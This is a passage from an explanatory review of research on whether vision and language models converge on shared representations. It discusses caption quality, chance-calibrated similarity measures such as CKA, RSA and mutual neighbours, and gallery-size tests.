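Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, followed up this suspicion. They compared 21 language models, from the older BLOOMZ to Qwen3, with the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The main difference from the earlier tests was that they used several sets of captioned images:

- WIT-1024, with its short and often uninformative Wikipedia captions.
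- CC3M, a collection of web images, with short captions written by a model.
- DOCCI, a collection of images with long descriptions written by people.
- The same DOCCI images, with the descriptions cut by a language model to 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their length.

Each test used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours. Herbst and colleagues drew five samples from every collection except WIT-1024, which has only 1,024 pairs, and averaged the scores. They then computed the correlation between the models' MMLU scores and their agreement with DINOv3.

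| Captions | Correlation with MMLU (r) | p-value | Approximate 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
| WIT-1024 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| DOCCI, cut to 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.32 to 0.85 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relation. The intervals in the last column are calculated from r and the number of models with a standard formula (Fisher's transformation) and do not come from the paper. The formula treats the 21 models as independent, but models from one family resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

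Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend extends to newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Correcting the DOCCI scores for chance left the correlation at 0.66. Agreement on DOCCI correlated even more strongly with ARC scores (r = 0.73). That correlation was weaker on WIT-1024 and on the shortened DOCCI captions, and there was little sign of it on CC3M. GSM8K scores had no significant correlation with agreement on DOCCI and no consistent one elsewhere.

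Poor captions could plausibly hide a difference between language models. In the English part of the Wikipedia collection, Koepke and colleagues counted 2,361 images captioned "Town hall". A better language model may encode far more about town halls than a worse one, but it can't determine from that caption whether the building is made of brick or glass. If the caption leaves out what distinguishes the picture, the better model's neighbours will match the vision model's no more closely than the worse model's do.

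The shortened captions are meant to show that the quality of a description matters rather than its length, but this part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The only example Herbst and colleagues print describes a toy bear in a blue hat, sitting on a floor. The original has about 177 words, and the version labelled 10% has 35, about a fifth as many. The short version still mentions the bear's colour, its hat and bow, the dresser behind it, a paddle, a cube game and the light on the floor, which is far more detail than a typical Wikipedia caption contains. If this example is representative, the experiment shows that the trend survives the loss of secondary detail, but leaves open whether it would survive captions as short as those of WIT-1024.

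CC3M also fits the explanation poorly. A model wrote its captions to describe the pictures, so they should be more relevant to them than encyclopaedia captions are, yet CC3M had the lowest correlation of all. Herbst and colleagues class these captions as noisy, but without a measure of noise that is independent of the result, it is hard to tell whether noise is the reason.

### How far the two results conflict

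The two studies' results hardly conflict on WIT-1024, the only test set they share. Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line drawn through old models predicts new ones, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether ability and agreement go together across old and new models combined. As the example with three models shows, ability and agreement can go together across the combined set even if the line fails to predict the new models. The numbers are also compatible. Among the 19 older models, the R² of 0.43 for MMLU corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. In the mixed set of 21, the correlation on the same captions is 0.46. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of language models and different vision models, but a lower correlation in the mixed set is what one would expect if the relation had weakened among newer models.

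The studies disagree about what causes the levelling-off. Koepke and colleagues interpret it as evidence against convergence, while Herbst and colleagues attribute it largely to a defect in the test set. The evidence from Herbst and colleagues does not yet show that they are right, for two reasons.

They did not repeat the extrapolation test on DOCCI. The correlation of 0.66 across 21 models could come mostly from the gap between weak older models and newer ones, even if agreement with vision models does not rise among the strongest. To show that the trend continues, they would have to fit a line to the older models on DOCCI and check whether the newer ones follow it, or report the correlation among the newer models alone.

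The other is that DOCCI differs from WIT-1024 in its pictures as well as its captions. Only the comparison between full and shortened DOCCI captions keeps the pictures the same, and the correlation changes little in that comparison, from 0.66 to 0.59. With so few models, the intervals for DOCCI and WIT-1024 also overlap widely. A cleaner experiment would keep the 1,024 Wikipedia images, replace their captions with detailed descriptions, and plot agreement against ability for all 55 models. If the recent models then fell on a rising line, the original captions would be the cause of the plateau.

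The choice of benchmark matters about as much as the choice of captions, and the two studies largely agree on its effect. Both find the weakest relation for GSM8K. ARC has the highest correlation on DOCCI, and of the four benchmarks where the old line fails, it fails least on ARC. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC and MMLU draw on factual knowledge of the world, some of which pictures also convey, while school mathematics depends on it much less. This seems plausible, since targeted training can make a model much better at arithmetic without changing how it represents a caption about a bear.

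It also raises the question of which kind of ability the hypothesis is about. If convergence comes from modelling the data well, as Huh and colleagues argue, bits per byte is the fairest measure, and on that measure the old line still partly fits the 36 recent models taken together. Koepke and colleagues can reply that Huh and colleagues used GSM8K themselves, and that the partial success on Wikitext disappears under RSA and CKA and within each group of recent models. Even so, a failure on GSM8K is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than a failure on Wikitext would be.

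A third difficulty with both studies is that they tested improvements only in language models, whereas Huh and colleagues expected agreement to rise as vision and language models improve together. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed vision model can limit agreement. They found the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2, so the cause is probably not just that the vision models are too small. But all four share a training method, which could also limit agreement. Herbst and colleagues used a newer vision model, DINOv3, but its score with Qwen3-8B on the old test, WIT-1024, was 0.143, slightly below the best result of 2024. Nobody has yet published a test with several generations of both vision and language models.

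The limit might also come from the data, in which case better models would not remove it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue for this view using captioned photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They compared the similarity of two photographs with the similarity of their captions. In one pair, a vision model gave two city scenes a similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night, scored only 0.44. In another, two captions about a small bird on a branch scored 0.97, but the photographs scored −0.06. The two similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of comparisons. The typical mismatch between a vision model and a text model was roughly three times that between two text models. Gideoni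 and colleagues attribute this to pictures and captions containing different information, so they expect it to persist at any scale.

This argument implies a ceiling on agreement, but agreement could grow for a long time before reaching it, so the argument counts more against the completeness claim than against the growth claim. The comparison of similarities also used small encoders, so its conclusion about scale is inferred from the nature of the data, not from a trend across models. Still, such a ceiling would produce roughly what Koepke and colleagues observed, and would do so sooner with captions that contain little information.

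For now, the claim that better language models agree more with vision models is well supported for language models from 2024 and earlier, when agreement is measured over fairly broad neighbourhoods. It is unsettled for newer models. Both studies leave out the most capable models of 2026. The test requires the numbers inside a model's layers, which outside researchers can obtain only for models whose weights are public.

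### Agreement and human judgement

All of these experiments treat an image and its caption as a match, although some captions fit their images much better than others. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) tested whether the agreement between models depends on how well people think the caption fits the image.

The researchers used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 choices by users of image generators. Each user wrote a prompt, received two generated images, and either picked the one they preferred or marked a tie. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these choices and sorted the images into a preferred and a non-preferred group. Both groups had the same prompts, so any difference in agreement had to come from the images.

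They measured agreement by fitting a linear map that predicts one model's embeddings from the other's, rather than by comparing neighbours or distances. They then applied the map to items held back from the fitting and averaged the correlations between predicted and actual values. They did this in both directions between language and vision, for several sizes of DINOv2 paired with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA models.

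In every pair of models, agreement was higher for the images that people preferred, and the difference was statistically significant in both directions. CKA and tests with three other families of language models (Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM) gave the same ordering. He and colleagues conclude that the agreement between vision and language models is fine enough to reflect distinctions that matter to people, even between two images made from the same words.

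The data support a somewhat narrower conclusion, because each score is for a whole group of images and does not show that the models could pick out the preferred image for a particular prompt. People may also have preferred an image because it was more attractive or had fewer visible defects, and a vision model trained mostly on real photographs might represent such an image more reliably even if it did not fit the prompt better. The experiment cannot separate these reasons from a better match in meaning.

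He and colleagues also varied the captions, using COCO, where five people have described each photograph. They had no human ratings of these captions, so they used CLIP's score for how well each caption matched its image. Captions with higher scores gave higher agreement between the vision and language models. CLIP's scores are known to follow human ratings somewhat, but CLIP is itself a model trained to match images with captions, so this result is only indirect evidence about people.

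When He and colleagues averaged a language model's embeddings of several captions for the same photograph, agreement with the vision model rose with each caption added. In the direction from vision to language, it levelled off at about ten captions, some of which were paraphrases written by Google's Gemini. Averaging had no such effect when they assigned the captions to the wrong photographs. A single caption seems to be a noisy sample of what a language model could represent about a scene, so a test with one short caption per image will tend to understate the agreement. He and colleagues did not examine whether such a test understates agreement more for better language models, which the explanation by Herbst and colleagues requires.

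## How much agreement is due to chance and model size

More capable language models are usually larger, with longer embeddings and more layers. Both properties can raise the similarity score even between two models that have nothing in common, so part of the rise in agreement could come from the way it is measured. Maria Brbić, a co-author of the 2026 study that raised this problem, explained it in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where Brbić works. Some common measures give a similarity well above zero even for two random, independent models that have never seen any data.

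### Wide embeddings look alike by chance

Linear CKA depends on how the coordinates of one model vary with those of the other. Suppose the vision model has d₁ coordinates and the language model d₂. For coordinate a of the vision model and coordinate b of the language model, the covariance over n items is

C(a, b) = Σᵢ xᵢ(a) yᵢ(b) / (n − 1)

where x and y are the centred embeddings. The numerator of CKA is proportional to the sum of C(a, b)² over all pairs of coordinates. Gröger and colleagues worked out this sum for two unrelated models, assuming that every coordinate has variance 1 and that coordinates within a model are uncorrelated. Each squared covariance then averages 1/(n − 1), and there are d₁ × d₂ of them, so the expected sum is

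d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,024 items, a typical chance covariance between two coordinates is only about 0.03, but embeddings of 768 and 3,200 coordinates have about 2.5 million covariances between them. CKA sums the squares of these covariances and divides by the amount of variation within each model, which leaves a chance level of order d/n when both models have d coordinates. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on d.

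Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the pairs:

average chance CKA = √(P₁P₂) / (n − 1)

P is a model's participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions. It is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For two pure-noise representations of 1,024 items, one with 768 coordinates and the other with 3,200, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.57. Trained models concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, for example 0.03 with participation ratios of 20 and 45.

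Unrelated points in a space of very many dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so two tables of these distances resemble each other whatever the items are. Gröger and colleagues prove that this also distorts the scores of models that do share something. In their idealised example, if the number of items stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the embeddings gain dimensions, however weak the true relation is.

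Procrustes similarity has the same problem, but RSA does not. In simulations with unrelated noise, its score stayed near zero at every width.

### The best of many layer pairs

The usual practice of reporting the highest score over all layer pairs inflates the result even if every score is noise. Gröger and colleagues put a limit on this effect. For M layer pairs with average chance score μ and random variation of size σ, the expected maximum is at most

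μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound does not require the layer pairs to be independent, which matters because neighbouring layers are usually very similar.

This effect grows slowly. Going from 384 layer pairs to 3,200, the number for two models with 40 and 80 layers, raises the factor √(log M) by 16%. The effect on the neighbour score is also small in absolute terms. If the items are treated as independent, chance scores with k = 10 and n = 1,024 vary by about 0.001 around their average of 0.01.

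CKA is more vulnerable because its chance level differs from layer to layer. A deeper model has more layers where the effective dimension, and therefore the chance score, might be high. Searching for the maximum score can then select the layers where width inflates it most.

### The correction, step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration, which works for any similarity measure:

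1. Compute the score s that the study will report. If that is the maximum over all layer pairs, compute the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Recompute the whole table of layer pairs and take its maximum again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in order, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
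4. Rescale the score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace negative results with 0.

Shuffling changes only which caption goes with which image. Both sets of representations keep their width, clusters and effective dimension, so the shuffled scores contain the same distortions as the real score. Taking the maximum across layers in each shuffle also reproduces the effect of searching for the best-matching layers. If the two models are unrelated, the calibrated score will exceed zero at most 5% of the time.

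For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the neighbour score on WIT-1024 was 0.135. If we assume a threshold of 0.012, the calibrated score is

(0.135 − 0.012) / (1 − 0.012) = 0.124

so almost all of the agreement remains. Now suppose that another pair of models has a CKA of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.21 (both numbers are invented for illustration). The score is below what shuffled captions can produce, and the calibrated score is 0.

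Calibration can remove a trend even when the individual scores stay above zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CKA rises from 0.20 for a small language model to 0.28 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.235. The calibrated score is 0.059 for both models, so the whole increase came from the rising chance level.

A high chance level leaves less room for real agreement, and dividing by 1 − τ compensates for this. In the idealised example by Gröger and colleagues, suppose the true CKA is 0.25 and each model has as many coordinates as there are items. The raw score would be about 0.625 and the chance level about 0.5. Subtracting the chance level from the raw score gives 0.125, and dividing by 1 − 0.5 recovers 0.25.

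### Re-analysing the 2024 comparison

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on WIT-1024. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability rank.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a kernel that falls off with distance | 0.83 | 0.35 |
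| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The correction hardly affects the measures based on neighbours, including the one Huh and colleagues used for their main result in 2024. They had already set CKA aside because its trend was so weak. The re-analysis therefore confirms their main result for these models, but removes much of the support for a broader claim about how all the items are arranged.

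The agreement also exceeds chance, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled baseline on both the global and the local measures. The increase with capability largely disappears on the global measures, though linear CKA still shows a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.45.

The 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models from three families, so they are far from independent and provide weaker evidence than their number might suggest. The Procrustes result comes from only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2, because the calculation takes a lot of computation. The comparison also leaves out RSA, the global measure that width does not inflate.

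The result for unbiased CKA is puzzling because this measure already averages zero under shuffling, and its chance scores vary by only about 0.0014 with 1,024 items, according to a formula from Shi and colleagues. Subtracting such a small, nearly constant threshold should not remove a trend unless the scores themselves are tiny. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed this measure's trend by 0.06 or less in each of four language-model families. They looked at trends within families, whereas Gröger and colleagues combined all the models, which may explain part of the difference.

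### The Aristotelian hypothesis

These results led Gröger and colleagues to their narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. They named it after Aristotle because his *Categories* discusses things defined by their relation to something else. According to this hypothesis, capable models increasingly agree that the two Yosemite cliffs belong near each other, but may still disagree about how close the cliffs are, or whether the group of cliffs lies nearer to castles or to clouds.

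The claim that models agree on neighbours is weaker than the original, because models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. Gröger and colleagues describe it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. They found little evidence of global convergence, but that does not rule it out.

Local convergence also gives less support to the claim about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that convergence on local, task-relevant structure does not justify conclusions about a unified structure of the world. Two models could agree on thousands of small neighbourhoods but arrange those neighbourhoods differently overall.

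The EPFL researchers contacted the MIT group before publishing. According to Brbić, "The response was very constructive." This is only the EPFL side's account. EPFL reports that AI systems do not converge toward a single universal representation, which is a stronger claim than the study makes.

The evidence that models disagree about local distances is weaker than the evidence that they agree about neighbours. Gröger and colleagues tested local distances using CKA with a kernel that falls off very steeply. Raw scores were close to 1, but corrected scores were about zero and, for most pairs of models, indistinguishable from chance. But the kernel was so steep that few pairs of items could have affected the result. If embeddings have length 1, two items with a similarity of 0.9 get a kernel value of only 0.00005. Each model's similarity table then consists almost entirely of each item's similarity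 to itself, so a corrected score of zero may mean only that there was almost nothing left to compare. With a less steep kernel, significant agreement reappeared, although its increase with model size levelled off.

### Local agreement or agreement on relations?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises a more basic objection. The neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways. The neighbour score measures small neighbourhoods and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA measures the whole set and depends on the size of the similarities. If the trend remains under only one measure, either difference could be responsible.

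The study separates the two by adding the missing combinations. It compares relations across the whole set by measuring the overlap between minimum spanning trees. A standard way to build such a tree is to go through all possible links from shortest to longest and keep each one that joins two items not yet connected. The finished tree connects every item to every other, whereas links between nearest neighbours may leave groups of items disconnected from each other.

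After correction for chance, tree overlap was significant in all 204 pairs and rose with model size. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and agreement was 0.77 for trees and 0.91 for neighbours. The two scores ranked the 204 pairs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

To bring in distances, the study gives each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

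weight = exp(−|log(length in vision model / length in language model)| / t)

Each model's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile to remove differences in overall scale. A smaller tolerance t makes the comparison stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01.

| Requirement | Neighbours: correlation with language-model size | Trees: correlation with language-model size |
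|---|---|---|
| Same links, any lengths | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| t = 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| t = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| t = 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| t = 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

A stricter requirement always lowers the scores, but it need not lower the correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The correlation falls for both measures, and much of the fall occurs by t = 0.1, which is not an especially strict requirement. This is better evidence than the steep-kernel test that distances fail to converge. It also suggests that the important distinction is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure.

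### How global is a spanning tree?

Shi and colleagues reply that tree overlap mostly repeats the information in the nearest-neighbour score. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because this is the item's shortest link and the item is still unconnected when the procedure reaches it. These links must make up at least half of any tree, and they made up about 84–85% in the models that Shi and colleagues tested.

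The six items on a line used earlier to compare the measures illustrate this. The models agree completely on the two groups, but each tree has only one link between the groups, and that link differs: it is C–D in the vision model's tree and B–D in the language model's. The other four links in the vision model's tree each join an item to its nearest neighbour. The trees share two links, B–C and E–F, both of which lie within a group.

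In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared tree links. The remaining shared links, which they call bridges, exceeded the chance level in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. But the researchers could not establish that this agreement increased with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the correlation at the last layer was 0.57 but not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

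The 88% figure is less damaging than it first appears, because nearest-neighbour links make up a similar share of each tree. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the models share bridges about three-quarters as often as they share nearest-neighbour links, so they do seem to agree on more than nearest neighbours. But the overall tree score includes too few bridges to show whether that part of the agreement is growing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* cautions that single tree links may be short and that the tree does not capture the full global arrangement.

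RSA is a more direct test, because most of the pairs it compares are not close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues found an RSA trend among older language models, which supports the view that agreement on relations extends beyond small neighbourhoods, at least for those models.

### When the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend really disappears. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, its threshold tends to reflect the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

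Suppose that the best layer pair of a small model has a CKA of 0.30 and that of a large model 0.36, each with a chance level of 0.05. Suppose also that some other layer pair has a chance level of 0.10 in the small model and 0.20 in the large one, and that these values set the thresholds. The calibrated score then falls from 0.22 to 0.20, although agreement in the best layers has increased. (All these numbers are invented.)

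The effect on real models varied by family. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum linear CKA over layers.

| Language-model family | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

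When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at either middle depth or the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families.

This supports their view that global convergence remains an open question, but their results are also fragile. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA trends are each based on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. Contrary to their prediction, correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA trend, so the order of the two steps cannot be the whole explanation.

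How the embeddings are prepared also matters. When Shi and colleagues truncated extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, CKA and the neighbour score both rose with model size at middle depth in the BLOOMZ family. Without truncation, both fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for the neighbour score, compared with 0.70 and 0.84 with truncation. The neighbour trend can therefore depend on truncation, even though it survives the correction for chance well.

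### What shuffling cannot settle

A calibrated score of 0.124 is clearly above chance, but shuffling doesn't show whether it is a lot of agreement or a little. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true value of similarity between representations to check a score against.

The correction also cannot separate the effect of capability from that of size, because the larger models in these families are usually more capable too. It removes the part of a score that size produces by chance. If the corrected score still rises with model size, the cause could be better modelling of the data or something else that changes with scale. Researchers would need models of equal size but different ability to tell which.

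A score above the baseline can reflect either broad or detailed agreement, because shuffling destroys every connection between images and captions at once. Two models would score above the baseline whether they agreed only on separating cars from dogs or on the make and pose of each car.

Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups when the items are not independent, for example when they come in clusters. The same method could test whether models agree on finer details. If researchers shuffled captions only among pictures of cars, the baseline would already include the agreement that these are cars, so only agreement about differences between cars could raise the score above it.

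## Agreement on categories and disagreement on detail

Agreement between two models can rise and still level off well short of complete agreement. A test of whether models come to agree completely has to include distinctions between very similar items, because models that agree on everything must agree on those too. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, a small collection may contain only one other car, so that car is the nearest neighbour in both the vision model and the language model, however differently the two represent cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about a car of the same make.

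### From a thousand items to 15 million

To test this in practice, Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA-3B. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set of items from which neighbours can come, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million captioned images from the web. Enlarging the gallery from 1,024 items to a million raised the average similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour (1 at most) from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

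Agreement between the two models fell steeply as the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. With ten neighbours per query, the mutual nearest-neighbour score dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 queries. With one neighbour per query, it dropped from 0.058 to 0.001, so the models agreed on the nearest neighbour for about one query in a thousand.

The score hardly changed when k stayed at 1% of n as the gallery grew. In a gallery of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, so this version measures agreement on broad categories at every gallery size.

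The fall has no obvious technical cause. It remained when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each gallery and corrected for chance, and when they replaced either model with a larger one or one from another family. They also had Google's Gemini write new captions of about 500 words each for the million Wikipedia images, which raised the scores overall but did not stop the fall. Galleries of up to 100,000 videos or audio clips showed the same pattern.

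### A stricter test

Shi and colleagues reply that keeping k fixed makes the test stricter as the gallery grows. With more items, a query's kth nearest neighbour is closer to it, so smaller differences between the models are enough to change which items count as neighbours. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. They also prove that, for any threshold distance in the second model, the number of neighbours that change between models lies between the number of the first model's neighbours that fall beyond the threshold and the number of its non-neighbours that fall within it.

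This explains at least part of the fall, but it is not enough to defend the completeness claim. Two identical arrangements score 1 in a gallery of any size, so models approaching full agreement should eventually pass the strict test. The objection is a better defence of the chance and growth claims, which do not require such fine-grained agreement.

The remaining overlap is also far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times the chance level for 15 million items, but that figure fits a gallery of one million. The chance level is k/n, which gives much larger ratios for 15 million:

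| Neighbours (k) | Gallery (n) | Score | Chance level (k/n) | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 10 | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 1 | 15 million | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

The score with k = 10 fell 17-fold while its ratio to chance rose from 14 to 12,000. To interpret this, suppose both models sort the gallery into the same groups of g items each, but arrange the items within each group independently of each other. The expected score is then roughly 10/g. A score of 0.135 corresponds to groups of 74 items, or 7% of the small gallery, and a score of 0.008 to groups of 1,250 items, or less than 0.01% of the large one. Models that agreed on groups that small would share much finer distinctions than the one between cars and dogs.

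However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches remaining in the larger galleries were near-duplicates their filtering had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels to one side. A single near-duplicate for one query in 12 would be enough to produce a score of 0.008. The ratio to chance therefore probably overstates how much detail the models share. On the other hand, the largest gallery consists of general web images instead of Wikipedia images, which may have contributed to the fall in the score.

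*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a distance-weighted neighbour score to make the test stricter without enlarging the gallery. Across the 204 pairs of models, the average calibrated score fell more than sixfold when the tolerance went from 0.1 to 0.01. At 0.01, a neighbour whose distance differs by 1% keeps over a third of its weight, so the distances for most shared neighbours must differ by more than 1%.

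### What models of the same modality achieve

Two vision models or two language models still agree substantially in a large gallery, so the strictness of the test cannot fully explain the drop in image-text agreement. With k = 1, Koepke and colleagues found scores of 0.59 to 0.62 between two sizes of OpenLLaMA and 0.35 to 0.45 between two sizes of DINOv2, in galleries of up to a million items. Over that range of gallery sizes, the image-text score fell about 50-fold, while no same-modality score fell by more than half.

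These two pairs set a high baseline because the models in each come from one family and share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder do not share a recipe and agreed less than these pairs did, but their agreement was still far steadier than that of the image-text pairs.

Shi and colleagues measured the difference more systematically by calculating how quickly each pair's score changed as the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 COCO photographs, with k = 10. In the table, a slope of −1 means the score halves whenever the gallery doubles.

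| Models compared | Pairs | Median slope | Change per doubling of the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same language model trained from different random seeds | 4 | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 15 | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance | | −1.00 | −50% |

A larger gallery therefore lowers some scores much more than others, and the size of the drop is informative about the models. The median image-text score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score for the same language model with different seeds barely changed.

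Shi and colleagues conjecture how the score would behave if the gallery grew without limit. If two representations match up to a local rescaling of distances, the score should approach 1. If they are related smoothly but with some local distortion, it should settle between 0 and 1. If one model keeps apart items that the other places arbitrarily close together, it should fall to 0. Shi and colleagues consider the collapse found by Koepke and colleagues consistent with this last case. They have not proved the conjecture, and a 64-fold increase in gallery size cannot determine a limit. If the conjecture is correct, the completeness claim fails for present models at fine scales.

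The slope of −0.57 is also well short of −1, the slope expected by chance. If a vision model and a language model agreed only down to some level of detail, their score would fall at the chance rate once the gallery was large enough to reach that level. That had not happened by 16,384 photographs, so the models still had something in common at the finest level of detail tested.

A more serious weakness of the same-modality baseline is that both models in a pair receive identical inputs, whereas an image and its caption contain different information. The gap between the image-text score and the baseline therefore reflects both what the caption leaves out and how differently the models organize the information that the image and caption share. A fairer baseline would compare language models that read captions written independently by two people for the same picture. Koepke and colleagues addressed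 the mismatch by giving the language models much fuller captions.

### Categories and details in ImageNet

For this, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words that Gemini wrote for each image. The category labels let them examine agreement between categories and within them separately. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, corrected all scores for chance, and expressed the image-text scores as a share of the agreement between vision models.

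| What the score compares | Image-text agreement as a share of vision-vision agreement |
|---|---|
| Kernels as wholes (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Order of distances between all pictures (RSA) | 51–58% |
| Order of distances within each category (RSA) | 77–85% |
| Order of distances between category averages (RSA) | 84% |

The last figure is calculated from their scores of 0.79 for image and text and 0.94 for the weakest pair of vision models. For all pictures, the RSA between vision models was about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3.

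Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on the coarse layout but organise the detail differently. The difference between CKA and RSA fits this view, because the directions of greatest variation dominate CKA but not RSA.

The within-category result fits less well with the idea that the models agree on categories and disagree on detail. If they disagreed mostly about details, such as what distinguishes one spaniel from another, the score within categories should be the lowest in the table, but it is well above the score for all pictures. The vision models may agree less with one another within categories, which would make the within-category score of 77–85% easier to reach, but this does not explain why the overall score is so low. Only about one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same category, so the order within categories has almost no effect on the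 overall RSA.

The distances between individual pictures from different categories must be what lowers the overall score. One such comparison is whether a particular spaniel is closer to a particular teapot than a particular lorry is to a particular church. Many of these distances are nearly equal, so small details in the pictures determine their order. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the pictures in each category, these details largely cancelled out and agreement rose.

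These are also the comparisons that Huh and colleagues thought should not count, as in their example of an orange and Bill Gates. The 51–58% figure is good evidence against the completeness claim as they stated it, since full agreement would include all distances. It is weaker evidence that the models disagree about what distinguishes similar things, and the gallery experiment is more relevant to that question.

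The ImageNet data also confirm that gallery size affects some measures more than others. As the number of pictures per category grew from 1 to 49, the neighbour score with a fixed k fell. RSA, CKA, the neighbour score with k = n/100, and a neighbour score that counts every item within a fixed distance of the query all stayed about the same.

Even vision models do not agree completely about which pictures are neighbours. With one picture per category, pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68. With 20 per category, they scored between 0.73 and 0.82, because each model could then fill a picture's list of neighbours with other pictures from the same category. A realistic upper limit for image-text agreement is therefore below 1 and depends on the collection of pictures.

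### How much longer captions help

Fuller captions increase agreement up to a point. On ImageNet, image-text scores stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and they remained below the scores for same-modality pairs. Within categories, the scores stopped improving at about 100 words. Results were similar for the original 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions by Gemini. As those captions lengthened, RSA between image and text rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with most of the improvement occurring by 250 words.

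The original Wikipedia captions scored lower than Gemini's captions of any length. Uninformative captions therefore caused part of the disagreement in the earlier experiments, including those by Gröger and colleagues. Their correction for chance cannot restore information that a caption lacks.

Koepke and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of the remaining gap between vision and language models. Captions may omit something visible, or both models may represent the same facts but organise them differently. They attribute the gap to organisation, because longer captions eventually stopped narrowing it even though language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length. Within ImageNet categories, six language models reached RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another.

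This is plausible, but the experiment leaves two other explanations open. Gemini's captions may have stopped adding new visual information as they got longer. It is hard to convey the exact posture of a dog or the texture of a wall in 500 words, and a captioning model may leave such details out. The other possibility is that averaging over tokens gives little weight to a detail that takes up five words of a 500-word caption. Longer captions might then stop helping even if the language model represents each detail well.

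### Which layers agree

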